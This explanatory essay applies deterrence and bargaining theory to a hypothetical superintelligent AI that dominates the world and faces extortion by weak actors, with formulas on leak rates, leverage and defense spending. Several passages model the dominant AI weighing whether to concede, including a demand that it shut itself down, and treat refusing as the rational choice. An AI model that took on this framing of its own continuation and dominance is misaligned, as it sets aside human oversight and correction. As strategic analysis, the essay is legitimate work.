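# The offense-defense balance between a superintelligent defender and weak attackers

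## A dominant AI, weak actors and the ways to answer a threat

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Political scientists have used it since the 1970s to explain why some periods are more prone to wars and arms races than others. AI researchers have adopted it because AI can help both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which engineers can use to repair the flaws and criminals can use to exploit them.

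A harder version of the problem arises if one AI system, or whoever commands it, becomes far more capable than everyone else. Nobody could beat it in an open contest, but small states, armed groups, individuals and lesser AI systems would still exist, and one of them might be able to spread an engineered disease or shut down a society's power and water. Suppose that actor threatens to do catastrophic harm unless the stronger side concedes. Can the stronger side build defenses good enough to ignore the threat, or do some attacks stay cheap and hard to stop, so that it has to bargain with actors who could never defeat it? The stronger side is the dominant AI, or the defender, and everyone else is a weak actor.

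North Korea is a rough analogy for a weak actor facing a dominant AI. It could not win a war against the United States, and its economy is tiny by comparison, but it has nuclear weapons, so American governments treat it with more caution than its size alone would warrant. It is unclear whether a much wider gap in ability would make that caution unnecessary.

The wider gap is an assumption. Writers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. As of December 2026, no system has that large a lead over everyone else, and people disagree about whether one ever will.

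### Why one dominant actor might not bring peace

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) doubted that the case for a single dominant actor is as simple as it looks. Such an actor seems preferable at first because it lowers the chances of conflict, at least once it has secured its position, since nobody else could hope to win a fight. But Clifton pointed out that international relations scholars have long compared the safety of different distributions of power among states.

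Extortion by weaker parties is another reason for doubt, separate from the one Clifton gave at that point. Extortion means demanding a concession under threat of a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Unlike an invader, who wants the territory it attacks, an extortionist wants the payment and gains little or nothing from the attack itself. Extortion belongs to a wider class of threats that push someone into giving something up, which military strategists call compellence. Mallory's *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, contrasts compellence with deterrence, which aims only to keep an opponent from acting. In the scenario, the weak actor uses compellence and the dominant AI tries to deter it.

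Elsewhere in the agenda, Clifton lists extortion among the failures of cooperation that advanced AI could make worse, and notes that carrying out a threat is wasteful for the threatener too. Causing harm takes resources and may bring retaliation or prosecution, so it is unclear why anyone would believe a weak actor's threat.

One answer comes from the game of Chicken, which the agenda uses as one of its models. Two drivers race toward each other. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the opponent must now choose between losing 1 and losing 10. A weak actor makes the same kind of commitment by rigging an attack to go off unless someone pays. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, will hurry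 to make such commitments before their opponents do. The dominant AI could also commit to never paying, and if both sides commit at once, the attack goes off and both lose, as when neither driver swerves.

### Retaliating and blocking

A defender facing such a threat can promise to retaliate, can block the attack, or can bargain. (It might also disarm weak actors or watch them closely enough to catch every plot, but that course raises questions of abuse and privacy that have little to do with whether a defense works. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in a report on AI misuse, sets the danger of terrorists against the danger of surveillance that keeps expanding.)

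The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to discourage an attack: *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens retaliation, and *deterrence by denial*, which makes the attack likely to fail. He developed the distinction in a Princeton monograph of 1959, an article of 1960 and a book, *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), when the United States was relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation to keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, quotes a description of denial as "having the capability to deny the other party any gains from the move". Snyder had in mind armies strong enough to stop an invader from taking ground.

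A thick steel lock on a parked bicycle deters by denial. The thief looks at it and walks on. A camera and an owner who always goes to the police deter by punishment, since the thief could take the bicycle but would probably regret it.

The two differ most when discouragement fails. If a thief tries anyway, the lock still protects the bicycle, while the camera does not. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, explains Snyder's view that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions and defense works on its capability to do damage. Denial does both with the same equipment. Snyder conceded that the line between denial and punishment is not perfectly sharp. For example, a thief who breaks an expensive tool on the lock is also punished by the loss.

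A formula from the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, makes the trade-off plain. Deterrence tends to hold when

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender's response takes effect, C is the attacker's cost, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the attacker's gain from success. Following Snyder's 1959 monograph, Yamashita gives punishment a high R and a generally low p, because a defender will hesitate before a hugely destructive reprisal that could bring another in return. Denial has a high p and a low R.

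If an attack is worth 10 to an attacker who would lose 100 in all from retaliation, deterrence holds once the chance of retaliation exceeds about 9 percent. Another attacker might value the attack equally but not care about retaliation, and stand to lose only an outlay of 1. To deter this attacker, the defender must stop the attack more than about 91 percent of the time.

For an extortionist, though, B has to be defined carefully, because the gain comes from the concession and not from the explosion. The defender therefore has to discourage the demand. A strong defense does this indirectly, by making the threat less frightening and the demand less likely to succeed.

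### Attackers whom punishment does not reach

Making R enormous would help a dominant AI less than one might expect, even though it could promise to ruin anyone who attacked it and would have the means to do so.

A defender can retaliate only if it knows who attacked. An actor who releases a pathogen anonymously, or routes an attack through other people's computers, lowers p, no matter how severe R is. Mallory describes states that act through proxies to leave the victim in reasonable doubt about who is responsible.

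The threat of retaliation does not deter suicidal attackers, because they have already accepted the worst it can do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) builds on this point in a scenario where advanced AI spreads to many actors, including terrorists. Nobody can impose retaliatory costs on some of these people, so mutual assured destruction does not apply to them and society must actually defend against each dangerous technology. According to the paper, that may be hopeless if some future technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. A dominant AI would be better placed than the ordinary governments in that scenario, but its superiority would not help it deter someone who is willing to die.

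Deterrence by punishment assumes that the other side values something the deterrer can put at risk, so it may not work on actors with little to lose. Mallory adds that all-out punishment can defeat its own purpose, since an aggressor with nothing left has no reason to stop. As a dominant AI takes over more of the world, more weak actors may conclude that they have already lost what they cared about, which would make them harder to deter with punishment.

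However, punishment should work better against extortion than against terrorism for its own sake, though not reliably. An extortionist wants something and must stay around, or leave something behind, to benefit from it. By making a demand, the extortionist also alerts the defender to the plot. But criminals who lock up a company's files often collect the ransom without being caught, and a demand such as "withdraw from this region" requires no handover at all.

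Strategists generally consider denial more reliable than punishment. Rushby reports this view from Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman, two leading writers on deterrence. Freedman argues that a defender who has to act on a denial threat gains control of the situation, whereas one who has to punish must keep coercing the attacker. According to *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies that Rushby cites, a defender can also demonstrate a working defense in exercises, but has difficulty proving in advance that it would retaliate. But Bryan Clark and Dan Patt, whom Rushby also summarizes, want the Pentagon to retire the idea of denial, partly because it is vague and imposes disproportionate costs on the defender.

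Deterrence by denial depends on what the attacker believes. A defense that nobody knows about will stop an attack but will not discourage one, and a weak actor who wrongly thinks it has found a gap may go ahead. The dominant AI would therefore have to defend well and also convince people, some of them reckless or badly informed, that it can.

### Bargaining

Mallory distinguishes two kinds of concession. Accommodation means granting a substantial but fairly painless part of the demand, and conciliation means removing obstacles to an agreement without granting much of the demand. Concessions that become too one-sided are called appeasement.

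The reason to bargain is that fighting is wasteful. Clifton retells an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100 and have an even chance of winning a war over it, but each would lose 20 in the fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is then worth 30 to each country. If they instead simulated the war and gave the territory to the simulated winner, the same gamble would be worth 50. Both do better this way, provided that they agree on the odds and keep to the result.

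Extortion has trouble meeting those conditions. A weak actor can prove that its weapon works by revealing how it works, but this may give the defender what it needs to block the weapon. The defender also cannot be sure that a weak actor paid this year will not return next year with the same threat. In the literature that Clifton draws on, private information and promises that neither side can trust are the most plausible reasons why rational parties fight. Extortion adds a problem that the territorial dispute lacks. The extortionist created the quarrel in order to get paid, and a defender known to pay gives others a reason to start their own.

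A threat's *leverage* is the largest concession that its target could rationally make in response. It depends on how much harm the attack would do and how likely the attack is to succeed.

### Measuring offense against defense

How likely an attack is to get through depends in turn on what each side must spend. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of the offense-defense balance in 1978. In his account, offense has the advantage when it is easier to beat an opponent's army and seize its land than to hold on to one's own. Jervis divided the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. The second is whether it is better to strike first with the forces one already has or to wait.

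In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann expressed the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a country guards its border with forces worth $100 million and an invader would need $300 million to break through, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage. If the invader would need only $20 million, the ratio is 0.2 and offense has the advantage.

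These definitions concern territory, but a weak actor threatening a dominant AI does not expect to take any. Success therefore has to be measured differently, and the balance depends on the measure chosen. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several measures in use, including monetary expense, the extent of the damage, and vulnerability to coercion. For example, a shield that stops nine missiles in ten does well at keeping a country functioning but fails to protect every city.

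The balance also depends on the kind of attack and, within one kind, on the target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favors offense, but it contrasts the Chrome web browser, whose frequent updates close security holes quickly, with critical infrastructure, where repairs lag and an attacker needs only one hole that the defenders missed. A single verdict on all cyberattacks would therefore be of little use.

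An offense-defense balance that favors offense does not by itself mean that a weak actor can get through a dominant AI's defenses, because the outcome also depends on each side's resources. Suppose that every dollar of attack takes ten dollars to stop. A defender with the same budget as the attacker would run out of money first, but a defender with a thousand times the attacker's budget could counter everything the attacker spends with 1 percent of its own. This calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same as both sides spend more and as the defender has more places to protect, which may well be false.

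*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* includes the view that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it toward defense either way and what matters is how AI will shift it. That is sensible advice for someone choosing which technologies to fund, but it does not apply to extortion. Whether a weak actor's threat works depends on whether the attack would succeed, and even after a large shift toward defense, success may still be likely enough that the attack is worth paying to avoid.

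Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a dominant AI could stop attacks with each kind of weapon that weak actors might obtain, using the resources it can spare. The second is whether stopping most attacks would remove the attackers' leverage. A defense that stops 99 attacks in 100 would reduce a threat to burn down a warehouse to a nuisance, but it would still leave a one percent chance that an attack meant to kill most of humanity succeeds.

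## How much a threat is worth when the attack may be stopped

Whether to pay off someone whose attack has a one percent chance of succeeding depends on how bad success would be and on the size of the demand. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first delivered as a lecture in 1959, gave the problem its basic form by describing coercion as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish.

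A victim who complies with a threat accepts a certain loss, while one who resists risks punishment. Ellsberg's *critical risk* is the probability of punishment at which the two options are equally bad. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) used the term for nuclear war, where it meant the chance of an enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg 1970) applied it to threats. A threat works if the victim thinks the probability of punishment is higher than the critical risk, so a threatener can make punishment seem more likely or compliance seem less harmful.

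### When conceding pays

A defense changes the calculation because the weak actor may carry out the threat and fail. Let c be the chance that it attacks after a refusal, q the leak rate, L the loss if the attack succeeds, D the cost of the demand, and R the cost of inviting further threats by giving in. (This R is unrelated to the R for retaliation in George's formula.) On average, refusing costs c × q × L and conceding costs D + R, so conceding pays only if

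c × q × L > D + R

Suppose the weak actor has a 50 percent chance of following through (c = 0.5), and let D = 3 and R = 2. If the attack would do 100 of damage, the defender does better to concede once the leak rate exceeds 10 percent, because 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. If the attack would do 10,000 of damage, the break-even leak rate is 0.1 percent. A defender whose shield stops 99 attacks in 100 therefore does better to refuse the demand in the smaller case. In the larger case, its expected loss is 50 if it refuses and 5 if it concedes.

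Rearranging the condition gives the weak actor's leverage, which is c × q × L − R, or zero if that number is negative. With the same c and R it comes to:

| Leak rate | Leverage if L = 100 | Leverage if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no defense) | 48 | 4,998 |
| 10% | 3 | 498 |
| 1% | 0 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 3 |

An attacker who could do 10,000 units of damage but faces a defense that is 99 percent effective has the same leverage as one who could do 100 units of damage to an undefended target.

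A defender can't lose more than everything it has, which limits how much even the worst threat is worth against an imperfect defense. Suppose L is everything the dominant AI has. With c = 0.5 and a leak rate of 0.1 percent, its expected loss from refusing is 0.05 percent of L, and it would be irrational to hand over more than that. But 0.05 percent of what a dominant AI controls could still be far more than the weak actor has ever owned.

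The expected loss from inviting further threats, R, can matter more than the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a demand for $10,000 that may cost the victim much more, because others learn that the victim pays. R would be 2 if 100 other groups each became 2 percentage points more likely to extract a concession worth 1. If 10,000 such groups were watching, R would be 200, and the break-even leak rate for the larger attack would rise from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent. Having many potential imitators therefore makes a rational defender harder to extort, although it also means the defender has more threats to withstand.

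A defender can also raise R on purpose by publicly pledging never to pay, which stakes its reputation on refusing. If the pledge raised R from 2 to 47, the defender would refuse the demand in the smaller case even with no shield. In the larger case, it would still need a leak rate below 1 percent to refuse, and if its defenses leaked more than that, it would give in and lose 50 instead of 5.

A clever extortionist will allow for this. Sechser (2010) argued in *Goliath's Curse* that even a government that cares about its reputation will give way if the challenger offsets the reputational damage with a smaller demand or a side payment. But once c × q × L falls below R, the defender would refuse any demand, however small, and the weak actor would have to offer something in return, which is closer to trade than to extortion.

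### Many attempts against one defense

The leak rate in the condition has to be the chance that at least one of the weak actor's possible attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a leak rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. With L = 100, that is just below the break-even rate, and an eleventh attempt would push it above. With L = 10,000 and ten attempts, the defender needs to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 0.01 percent.

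Attacks on the same defense may well not be independent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the defense has a flaw that lets through every attack of a certain kind, and that otherwise it stops them all. A single attack then has a 1 percent chance of success, and so do ten attacks together, because they all succeed or all fail. If one success would do all the damage, as with a contagious disease, the defender is much safer against ten such attacks than against ten with independent 1 percent chances. If each attack would destroy a different city, the average loss is a tenth of a city in both cases, but with the shared flaw the defender loses either nothing or all ten cities.

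If attacks have independent chances of success, then after one gets through, the next still has a 1 percent chance. If the risk instead comes from a possible flaw shared by all the defenses, the first success shows that the flaw exists, and until the defender repairs it, the next threat is worth as much as one against no defense. In the case where L = 10,000, the weak actor's leverage would jump from 48 to 4,998. A dominant AI that used the same excellent design everywhere would be especially exposed to this risk.

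A defender's doubts about its own shield also add to the leak rate it should plan for. If it is 99 percent sure that the shield works perfectly but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it does not work at all, it should act as though the leak rate were 1 percent. Testing reduces this doubt slowly. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below 10 percent takes 29 successful tests in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000, assuming that the tests resemble real attacks.

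### How much the weak actor would get

A weak actor may get a concession smaller than its leverage. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash argued, from a few axioms about what a reasonable deal looks like, for what Rasmusen (2020) describes as a 50-50 split of the surplus from a bargain. In 1953 Nash added a step before the bargaining, in which each side commits to a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. The threats determine how badly each side would do without a deal. The two sides then make a deal and split evenly whatever they save by avoiding the threats.

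Suppose that attacking costs the weak actor k. Without a deal, the defender loses qL on average and the weak actor loses k. A deal saves qL + k between them, and each is entitled to half of it. The weak actor therefore ends up with −k + (qL + k)/2, which is a transfer from the defender of

(qL − k)/2

With L = 100 and k = 2, the transfer is 49 if there is no defense, 4 if the leak rate is 10 percent, and zero if it is 2 percent. Below 2 percent the formula turns negative, so the weak actor does better by making no threat. With no defense, the condition for conceding implies that the defender would pay up to 100 if the weak actor is certain to follow through and paying has no effect on anyone else. The weak actor would accept a loss of up to 2 to avoid carrying out the attack, and 49 is halfway between 100 and −2.

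The threat becomes worthless when the leak rate falls to k/L, the cost of the attack divided by the damage it would do. For an attack that costs 2 and would do 10,000 of damage, that is 0.02 percent. Making attacks more expensive therefore helps as much as blocking them. If k rose from 2 to 20, the threat would be worthless at a leak rate of 0.2 percent.

Nash's theory also allows the defender to make threats. In an example from the extortion essay, Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000, but under Nash's formula she could expect $4,750. The essay then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is sure to press it in reply, pressing Alice's button costs Bob $11,000 and Alice $2,500 in total, and the transfer falls to $4,250. If Bob instead had a device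 that blocked Alice's button nine times in ten, the transfer would be $250.

A dominant AI could threaten Alice with much more than $2,000 of damage. Retaliation that cost Alice another $9,500 and cost Bob nothing would reduce the transfer to zero. This would work only if the AI could find Alice and she cared about the damage.

### What the bargain depends on

Nash assumed that both sides can commit themselves. Splitting the savings evenly also requires transferable utility, meaning that whatever one side gives up is worth the same amount to the other. Both assumptions are doubtful when a weak actor threatens a dominant AI.

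A weak actor that attacks after a refusal loses k and gains nothing, so the victim needs some other reason to believe it is committed to attacking. Ellsberg's lecture lists four ways to make such a threat believable. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, stake something they lose if they back down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear or be irrational. If none of these works, c and leverage are both close to zero, even with no defense.

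As in Chicken, the defender might commit first, but superior intelligence may not ensure that it does. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that even two agents that could predict each other perfectly would have no obvious solution, since the threatener could commit and the victim could foresee it and give in. If only one side predicts well, that side may be worse off. A person facing an AI that can read people, but that people cannot read, can make a commitment and count on the AI to notice it, while the AI might be unable to convince anyone of its own commitment.

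A weak actor might attack even after being paid, so the condition for conceding depends on how much paying reduces the chance of an attack. If the chance is 50 percent after a refusal and 20 percent after a payment, paying lowers it by only 30 percentage points, and the break-even leak rate for L = 100 rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent. An extortionist with a reputation for cheating therefore has less leverage.

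Transferable utility is a fair approximation when the demand is for money. It fails when a weak actor demands that the dominant AI shut itself down or abandon a policy, because there may be no way to concede 49 percent of that. Suppose the defender would lose 60 by meeting a demand that cannot be divided, L is 100, and the weak actor is sure to attack if refused. With no defense, the defender gives in and loses 60, more than Nash's 49. With a leak rate of 50 percent, its expected loss from an attack is only 50, so it refuses and the weak actor gets nothing. Other demands are more hopeful, because recognition, or a medicine that a dominant AI can make for almost nothing, may be worth much more to the weak actor than the defender loses by giving it.

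In Rasmusen's model, where both bargainers choose how tough to be and toughness can prevent a deal, the more risk-averse side gets the smaller share. A defender that weighs a catastrophe more heavily than its expected harm would suggest should therefore expect to concede more.

### Partial defenses can raise the risk of attack

A better shield is always good for the defender, but it may make an attack more likely. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) showed this in a model of a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state.

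Neither side in the model would deliberately start a nuclear exchange. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Powell had them compete by letting the crisis continue, which raises the risk that events get out of control. The crisis resembles an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to run the greater risk wins, but both sides are exposed to the risk until the loser drops out. If everyone knows which side will tolerate more risk, the other gives way at once, so crises happen when both sides think they might win.

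Powell defined a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster that it would accept in order to prevail. If w is the value of prevailing, s the cost of backing down and d the cost of disaster, resolve is (w + s)/(w + d). A defense of effectiveness e, between 0 and 1, reduces the expected cost of disaster, so resolve becomes

(w + s)/(w + (1 − e)d)

Here 1 − e is the leak rate. If the defender gains nothing by prevailing except not having to meet the demand, w is zero and the formula reduces to Ellsberg's critical risk, where D + R is the loss from backing down and L is the loss from disaster. For losses of 5 and 100, resolve is 5 percent with no defense. A shield that stops half of all attacks raises it only to 10 percent, and one that stops 90 percent raises it to 50 percent. With a shield that stops 95 percent, the defender would hold out even if an attack were certain.

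That steep rise at the end helps to explain Powell's first finding, that missile defense does little for American freedom of action unless it is very good. The second finding is less intuitive. As defenses improve from a low level, the United States becomes willing to push harder against an opponent that used to have the clear advantage in resolve. It is now less obvious who will back down, so crises become more dangerous. The chance of a nuclear attack rises and does not fall below its original level until the defense is nearly flawless. The chance that a weapon actually lands also rises at first. (To see how this is possible, suppose that a shield which stops half of all attacks triples the chance of one from 1 to 3 percent. The chance of a hit goes from 1 to 1.5 percent.)

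Powell emphasized that this result does not depend on overconfidence. The United States knows how good its defense is. It accepts a greater risk of being hit, but it is better off on average because it wins more of what it wants. Powell described the numbers behind the curves as only suggestive. He assumed, for example, that the United States is 90 percent sure its opponent would accept at least a 10 percent risk of disaster.

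The condition for conceding produces the same effect without any auction. With L = 100 and a leak rate of 11 percent, the defender concedes the 5, and nobody attacks if the weak actor keeps its word. At 9 percent, the defender refuses, the weak actor attacks half the time, and the chance of a successful attack rises from zero to 4.5 percent. The defender is slightly better off because it loses 4.5 on average instead of 5, but the people it protects might not consider this an improvement. Lowering the leak rate further reduces the risk again, to 0.5 percent at a leak rate of 1 percent.

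How far Powell's model applies to a dominant AI is debatable, because the model assumes that the small state fears disaster as much as the United States does, and many weak actors may not. But it probably still holds that a regime fighting for survival will usually run greater risks than a country trying to overthrow it. For this reason, Powell expected nuclear weapons to protect such a regime even against a United States with missile defenses, unless the defenses were almost perfect. Weak actors would likewise be least likely to back down if the dominant AI threatened their existence, and would have less resolve in a dispute over money or territory.

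In Powell's model, both sides know how well the defense works. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, doubted that governments would know this. They argued that even an effective limited missile defense would restore little freedom of action to the United States, because American leaders would remain unsure of it and still worry about their cities. They also did not expect it to make a small state less likely to attack, since the threat of retaliation should already deter one.

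### What each side believes about the defense

Denial deters only attackers who believe the defense will work, but this weakness matters less against extortion than it might seem, because the defender decides whether to pay based on its own estimate of the leak rate. The weak actor's beliefs determine whether it makes a demand or launches an attack. If it overestimates the leak rate, the defender can still refuse to pay, and the attack will still probably fail.

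Attackers' disbelief in the defense also raises the chance that an attack gets through. Ten groups that each wrongly think they have found a gap, and each make one independent attempt at a leak rate of 1 percent, have the same 9.6 percent chance of at least one success as one group that tries ten times. A defender that overestimates the leak rate will pay to stop attacks that would have failed, and a weak actor who knows this can profit by threatening to use a useless weapon.

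If the defender hides its defenses, the weak actor has to guess the leak rate. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the coercer's dilemma, in which larger demands bring larger gains but a greater risk of war. Suppose L is 10,000, c is 0.5 and R is 2 as before, and the weak actor knows the leak rate is either 10 percent or 1 percent. The defender would accept a demand for 48 in either case, but would accept a demand for 498 only if the leak rate is 10 percent. If the two rates are equally likely, the larger demand yields 249 on average, so the weak actor will choose it over the certain 48. If the leak rate is actually 1 percent, the defender refuses, and half the time an attack follows that the smaller demand would have avoided.

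A defender with poor defenses has good reason to hide how poor they are. In the same example, the weak actor would settle for 48 if it put the chance of the higher leak rate below about one in ten, which would save a poorly defended target 450. But this gives every defender a motive to claim that its defenses are excellent, so the claim alone is weak evidence.

A defender with excellent defenses therefore wants to prove how good they are. If the leak rate is 0.01 percent, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5, which is less than R, so the defender will refuse every demand. A weak actor who knew this would not bother to threaten. Once well-defended actors routinely prove their strength, others will start to take silence as a sign of weakness, so actors with middling defenses will have to reveal theirs as well.

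Proof would not guarantee peace. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) models two states that bargain over a division of benefits and can hurt each other between offers. They know everything about each other, gain nothing from fighting, and both prefer peace. In the model, they may still fight for a time before settling, because each expects a worse settlement if it is the first to depart from that pattern. This fits a long campaign of attacks better than a single ultimatum. The paper also concludes that a reduced ability to hurt the enemy is a major reason to stop fighting, which is encouraging for a defender that relies on blocking attacks.

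Showing how a defense works can also help attackers get past it. In the example with excellent defenses, a disclosure that raised the leak rate from 0.01 to 0.1 percent would raise the weak actor's leverage from none to 3. The defender would do better to demonstrate results and keep the methods secret, for instance by inviting outsiders to bring their own test attacks. Secrecy helps most against people who want to cause harm whatever they are offered, since no demonstration would deter them and a hidden defense may catch them unprepared, while openness helps most against extortionists. A dominant AI would probably face both kinds of attacker, often without knowing which was which.

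## How defense scales with spending and with the size of what must be defended

A defender has to pay for a low leak rate. If the exchange rate between attack and defense stayed fixed, a dominant AI could buy any leak rate it liked, because it could counter everything a much poorer attacker did even if defense cost ten times as much as attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that the exchange rate can change a great deal as spending grows. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, more spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

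### Success as a function of spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with a contest success function, F(A, D), which economists use to study competition. A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's (in the last section D was the cost of a demand), and F is the attacker's expected success. Success could mean the amount of land captured, the number of missiles that hit a ship, or the probability that an attack works at all. When it means that probability, F is the leak rate.

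Analysts can measure investment in money, in weapons or by how heavily the spending burdens the actor. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the last is often the most relevant to strategy but is hard to measure. The choice of measure matters here because a sum that a dominant AI would hardly notice could ruin a weak actor.

Some older definitions of the balance implicitly assume that the ratio is the same at every level of spending. In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones wrote that if a state must invest $3 million to defeat defenses worth $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This implies that $3 billion is just enough to defeat defenses worth $1 billion. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio avoids this assumption because it is based on the forces the defender has actually deployed, so it can change as the defender spends more.

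Garfinkel and Dafoe built two measures that allow for such changes. *Ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. If an invader needs $20 million to get past defenses worth $100 million, the ratio is 5, and a higher ratio means an easier attack. (Glaser and Kaufmann use the inverse, which here is 0.2.) *Success-from-a-ratio* is how well the attacker does when the two sides' investments are in a fixed ratio, such as one to one. If these measures first rise and then fall as the defender's investment grows, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

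A border wall shows why defense might gain when both sides spend more. Attackers go to the gaps, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

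Their invasion model illustrates the same point with numbers. A front has ten points, and each side can usefully fight with at most one unit of troops at each point. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has 2 units, the attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points, meets 0.2 units at each, loses 0.4, and gets 0.6 through, for a total of 1.2. With 4 units on each side, the total falls to 0.8. With 5, it is zero, because the defender has half a unit at every point and an attacker of any size cannot fit enough troops into one point to break through.

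### Undiscovered software flaws

The cyberattack model concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let N be the total number of flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if its effort is large enough. Each of them is useful only if the defender has missed it, which has a probability of (N − D)/N. The attacker can therefore expect

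S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

usable flaws. With 10 flaws and equal efforts of 5, the attacker gets 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. With efforts of 9 it gets 0.9, and with efforts of 10 it gets none.

A dominant AI would put far more effort into finding flaws than a weak actor would. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and the defender finds 100 while the weak actor finds 1. Despite this 100-to-1 disadvantage, the weak actor still expects to have 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender has found only a tenth of the total. If the defender finds all 1,000, the weak actor has none, and spending more would not help it.

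The next table shows how much the attacker must find, in the same system, to expect one usable flaw.

| Flaws the defender finds, out of 1,000 | Flaws the attacker must find | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 90 |
| 500 | 2 | 250 |
| 900 | 10 | 90 |
| 990 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | Cannot succeed | None |

The defender outspends a successful attacker by 90 to 1 whether it has found a tenth of the flaws or nine tenths. The spending ratio is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how much of the attack surface the defender has covered.

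The size of the attack surface matters for the same reason. In a system with 100,000 flaws, the effort that fully secured the smaller system would find only 1 percent of them, so a flaw found by a lone attacker would be usable 99 times in 100. A dominant AI that took charge of more machines and people would have to raise its spending in proportion to keep the same leak rate, while the weak actor would not have to spend more.

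The weak actor's leverage depends directly on how many flaws the defender has found, and the defender gets rid of the threat only when it has found nearly all of them. Suppose one usable flaw is enough to carry out the larger attack from the last section, and the weak actor finds one. Its leverage is still 498 when the defender has found 900 of the 1,000 flaws, and falls to 3 only when the defender has found 999.

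Two of the model's assumptions are that effort finds flaws at a constant rate and that the two sides' discoveries are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed both and found the same basic pattern. With diminishing returns, the last flaws would presumably take the most effort to find, which would hurt a defender who needs to find them all.

The defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws. If both search in exactly the same order, a defender who finds 100 flaws has already found the one that the weak actor finds, so the expected number of flaws that the weak actor finds and the defender misses falls from 0.9 to zero. Superior spending then works even at low coverage. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized search tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do. But a weak actor who understood this would search in unusual places. The security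 researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have rediscovered a flaw that a defender finds, so finding flaws does little to protect anyone. In the model, his conclusion holds at low coverage but not at high coverage.

### What saturation requires

The invasion and the software flaws are special cases of a general model, in which an attack surface consists of many separate points and each side invests to cover some of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee that increased spending favors the attacker at first and the defender later, though this pattern can also occur when not all four hold.

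*Local defense superiority* means that an attack on a point almost always fails if the defender covers that point as fully as possible. This holds for software flaws, since no one can exploit a flaw that the defender has found and fixed. *Defensive saturation* means that, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point this fully. *Gap exploitation* means that, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have a real advantage at one or more points. *Aggregative success* means that an attack fails overall if it fails at every point, but achieves something substantial if it succeeds at even one.

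Saturation is the condition that matters most for a dominant AI, and it may not hold for every weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that it holds for missile defense but thought it more plausible for defense against drone swarms. They left attacks with pathogens, phishing and terrorism for future work, so their paper does not settle whether saturation holds for some of the attacks that a weak actor would be most likely to threaten.

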